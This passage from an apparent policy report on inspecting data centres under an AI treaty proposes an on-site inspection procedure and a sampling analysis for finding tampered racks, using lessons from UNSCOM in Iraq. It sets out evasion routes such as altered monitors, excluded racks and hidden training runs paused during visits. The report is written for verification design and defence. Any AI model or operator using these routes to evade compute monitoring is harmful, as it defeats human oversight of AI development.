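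The memorandum left open how long access to the sites would last, and the two sides never settled the question. It covered "initial and subsequent entries", which Iraq took to mean visits for a limited period, while UNSCOM expected access for as long as it monitored the country.

Cooperation then broke down over other matters. In July 1998, an inspector at the air force headquarters found a document on chemical munitions, and an Iraqi official took it from him. The United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) recounts that in August Aziz refused to hand over the document and demanded that UNSCOM certify Iraq as free of banned weapons. UNSCOM's chairman said he lacked the evidence to do so, and on 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation with the disarmament work. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December, just before four days of American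 and British air strikes. Inter Press Service reported that Iraq refused to let the staff return.

American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq's resistance to inspection had therefore been poor evidence of what it still had. Rules for data embassies could prevent some disputes over access by stating how long the right of access lasts and making the chief inspector's decisions final during a visit.

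### A procedure for the hypothetical site

Suppose the guest state in the hypothetical case has accepted inspections, and the inspectorate wants to know whether the site has trained an undeclared model. The inspectorate already has a register of the chips in each of the 1,000 racks. It has fitted tamper-evident seals and power sensors, and it receives a daily digital fingerprint of the job log. An inspection could follow these steps, which draw on the older treaties and on AI verification research but which no inspectorate has tried.

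1. **Notice.** The inspectorate notifies the host and the guest at the same moment, six hours before the team reaches the building. From then on, the guest may not delete or move the records that the inspectors are entitled to see. The operator immediately sends a new fingerprint of the log.
2. **Sealing the perimeter.** Inspectors watch the doors and loading bays, and the guest searches departing staff for storage devices while an inspector looks on. The guest also suspends remote administrator access and limits outgoing traffic to what its public services need. Otherwise it could send a two-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit connection in less than three minutes.
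3. **Guest escorts.** The guest may send up to two escorts for each inspector. In Iraq, the escorts often outnumbered the inspectors by five to one and slowed the work. Host officials stay outside unless the guest accepts them. The inspection goes ahead even if the escorts fail to appear.
4. **Covered screens.** The guest may cover screens and turn off displays, but it may not switch off accelerators or hide seals and sensors. If it covers anything else, it must offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.
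5. **Random choice of racks.** Each side writes down a secret number, and they reveal the two numbers together. A program that both sides have checked turns the sum into a list of 57 racks, so neither side can steer the choice. The guest may not open or move any rack until the checks are over.
6. **Chips and seals.** A guest technician opens each chosen rack. The inspectors compare the chips with the register and examine the seals, sensors and network connections. If they had 84 hours, as under the chemical weapons rules, one team working around the clock could spend almost 90 minutes on each rack.
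7. **Analysis on site.** The inspectors examine the logs, code and saved weights on their own computers in a locked room, and repeat random parts of the declared training runs there. The computers stay in the room afterwards under both sides' seals.
8. **A yes-or-no report.** The inspectors answer questions that both sides agreed on in advance. Did the chips match the register? Were the seals intact? Did the log match its fingerprints? Did the repeated computations match the saved results? Did the guest give the agreed access? The report also gives the number of racks they checked, so that the guest can't present a brief visit as a full search. The guest may confirm that the report contains nothing else, but it may not change an answer.

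The computers in the locked room would be the hardest part to arrange. The guest would worry that they contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors would worry that the guest had rigged them to report a match. Baker and colleagues say that small clusters that both sides can physically secure still need to be built. Scher and Thiergart call the need for computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

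One partial solution comes from research on verifying nuclear warheads. The inspectors bring several identical computers, the guest picks one at random to take apart, and the inspectors use another. If the guest finds nothing suspicious in the first, it has some reason to trust the second. The inspectors could take a different computer home after each visit to look for tampering, but only if the guest was satisfied that they had erased its storage.

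### How many racks to check

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that inspectors could protect trade secrets by checking only randomly chosen chips or racks, and only for tampering with remote monitoring features. These inspections would be the last stage of his gradual plan for an international AI agency. He notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

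The number of racks that inspectors need to check depends on how many the guest has altered. Suppose the guest has tampered with the monitoring devices on 50 of the 1,000 racks. The 3,600 accelerators in those 50 racks could perform 10^25 calculations in about 32 days.

The first rack that the inspectors draw is unaltered with probability 950/1,000. If it is, the second is unaltered with probability 949/999, and so on down to 894/944 for the 57th. Multiplying the 57 fractions gives the probability that the inspectors miss every altered rack, which is about 0.049. They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, if K of N racks are altered and the inspectors check n of them:

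P(at least one found) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the guest lets the inspectors check only 20 racks, the probability falls to about 65%. The table gives results for other numbers of altered racks.

| Altered racks out of 1,000 | Chance of finding one with 20 checks | Chance with 57 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
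| 10 | 18% | 45% | 258 |
| 50 | 65% | 95% | 57 |
| 100 | 88% | Over 99% | 29 |

A small violation is much harder to find. Ten racks hold 720 accelerators, enough to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 16 days. Inspectors would have to check more than a quarter of the racks in the hall to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

The formula assumes that the choice is random, that the list of racks is complete and that the guest cannot repair a rack between the draw and the check. It also assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered rack when they examine it. If they recognised one only half the time, checking 57 racks would give a 77% chance of success instead of 95%.

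Inspectors can also mistake a normal rack for an altered one. If 1% of normal racks looked altered, a sample of 57 normal racks would produce at least one false alarm about 44% of the time. The team would need time to re-examine a suspicious rack before answering "no" to a question that could lead to sanctions.

The assumption that every rack is in the draw matters most. If the guest could exclude 100 racks because they held state secrets, it could put all 50 altered racks among them. The inspectors could then check all of the other 900 and find no alterations. A guest should therefore be free to cover the screens on a sensitive rack but not to remove the rack from the draw.

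Even a perfect sample would show only whether anyone had tampered with the machines or their monitors, so inspectors would still need the power readings and repeated computations.

### Could secrets leak?

The procedure above addresses a developer's possible fear that an inspector will leave with its model weights. The weights stay in the building, the guest can search inspectors on their way out, and a handful of yes-or-no answers carry far too little information to reproduce a two-terabyte file. The questions have to be fixed in advance, because inspectors who could keep adding questions might learn much more.

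Older inspection systems have dealt with similar fears. The safeguards rules in IAEA (2026) require the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and restrict what its staff may disclose. In a background paper, the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment found an unavoidable trade-off between gathering evidence on chemical weapons and protecting trade secrets, but concluded that companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing for inspections. A guest state could prepare by keeping its population register on separate racks, where inspectors would check the chips and seals but have no reason to open files.

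Some risk would remain, because the inspectors would learn the layout of the hall and the models of its chips, and the computers in the locked room would hold some of the guest's most valuable files in one place. Industry may not accept even a small risk. Belfield recalls that American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspection system.

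### Could inspectors be spies?

Iraq called UNSCOM's surveillance aircraft a "US spy plane" and expelled the commission's American inspectors in November 1997. The suspicion had some basis, as American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

The chemical weapons rules reduce this danger by barring nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team that carries out a challenge inspection. The requesting state may send an observer, but the inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees. Inspectors may not seek information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and may not keep any they collect by accident.

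Under these rules, if the United States requested an inspection of a Chinese data embassy, the team could not include American or Chinese engineers, even though many of the people who know AI hardware best are from those two countries. The rules also can't stop an inspector from describing what she remembers to her own government. The safest approach for the guest is to limit what the inspector sees and keep her equipment on site.

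### Could the guest delete the evidence first?

Six hours' notice gives the guest time to erase a training log, but the daily fingerprints would reveal the deletion. Deleting the log would breach the guest's duty to preserve records, whatever the log contained.

A guest that never logged the forbidden run would have no record of it to delete. It could stop the run when the notice arrived, remove the weights before the inspectors sealed the perimeter and resume after they left. The main evidence would then be the power sensor readings, which would show weeks of unexplained heavy use followed by a sudden drop. If the guest claimed it had been running a large permitted job, it would have to give the inspectors a record of that job to test.

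### Could the limits make the inspection worthless?

A guest could accept managed access in principle and then ask for so many limits that the inspectors learned almost nothing. An AI agreement could guard against this by setting a minimum number of racks that the inspectors may examine. If the guest allowed only 20, the inspectors could ask for two more visits, with a new draw each time. Three visits of 20 racks give slightly more than a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 altered racks, but only if the guest does not repair them between visits, so the seals would have to reveal any repair.

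If the guest refused the extra visits and offered no alternative, the inspectors should answer "no" to the question about access. Members of the agreement could then treat the visit as a refusal. Otherwise, a guest with 50 altered racks could admit inspectors once, let them check 20 racks in total, and have slightly more than a one-in-three chance of receiving a clean report.
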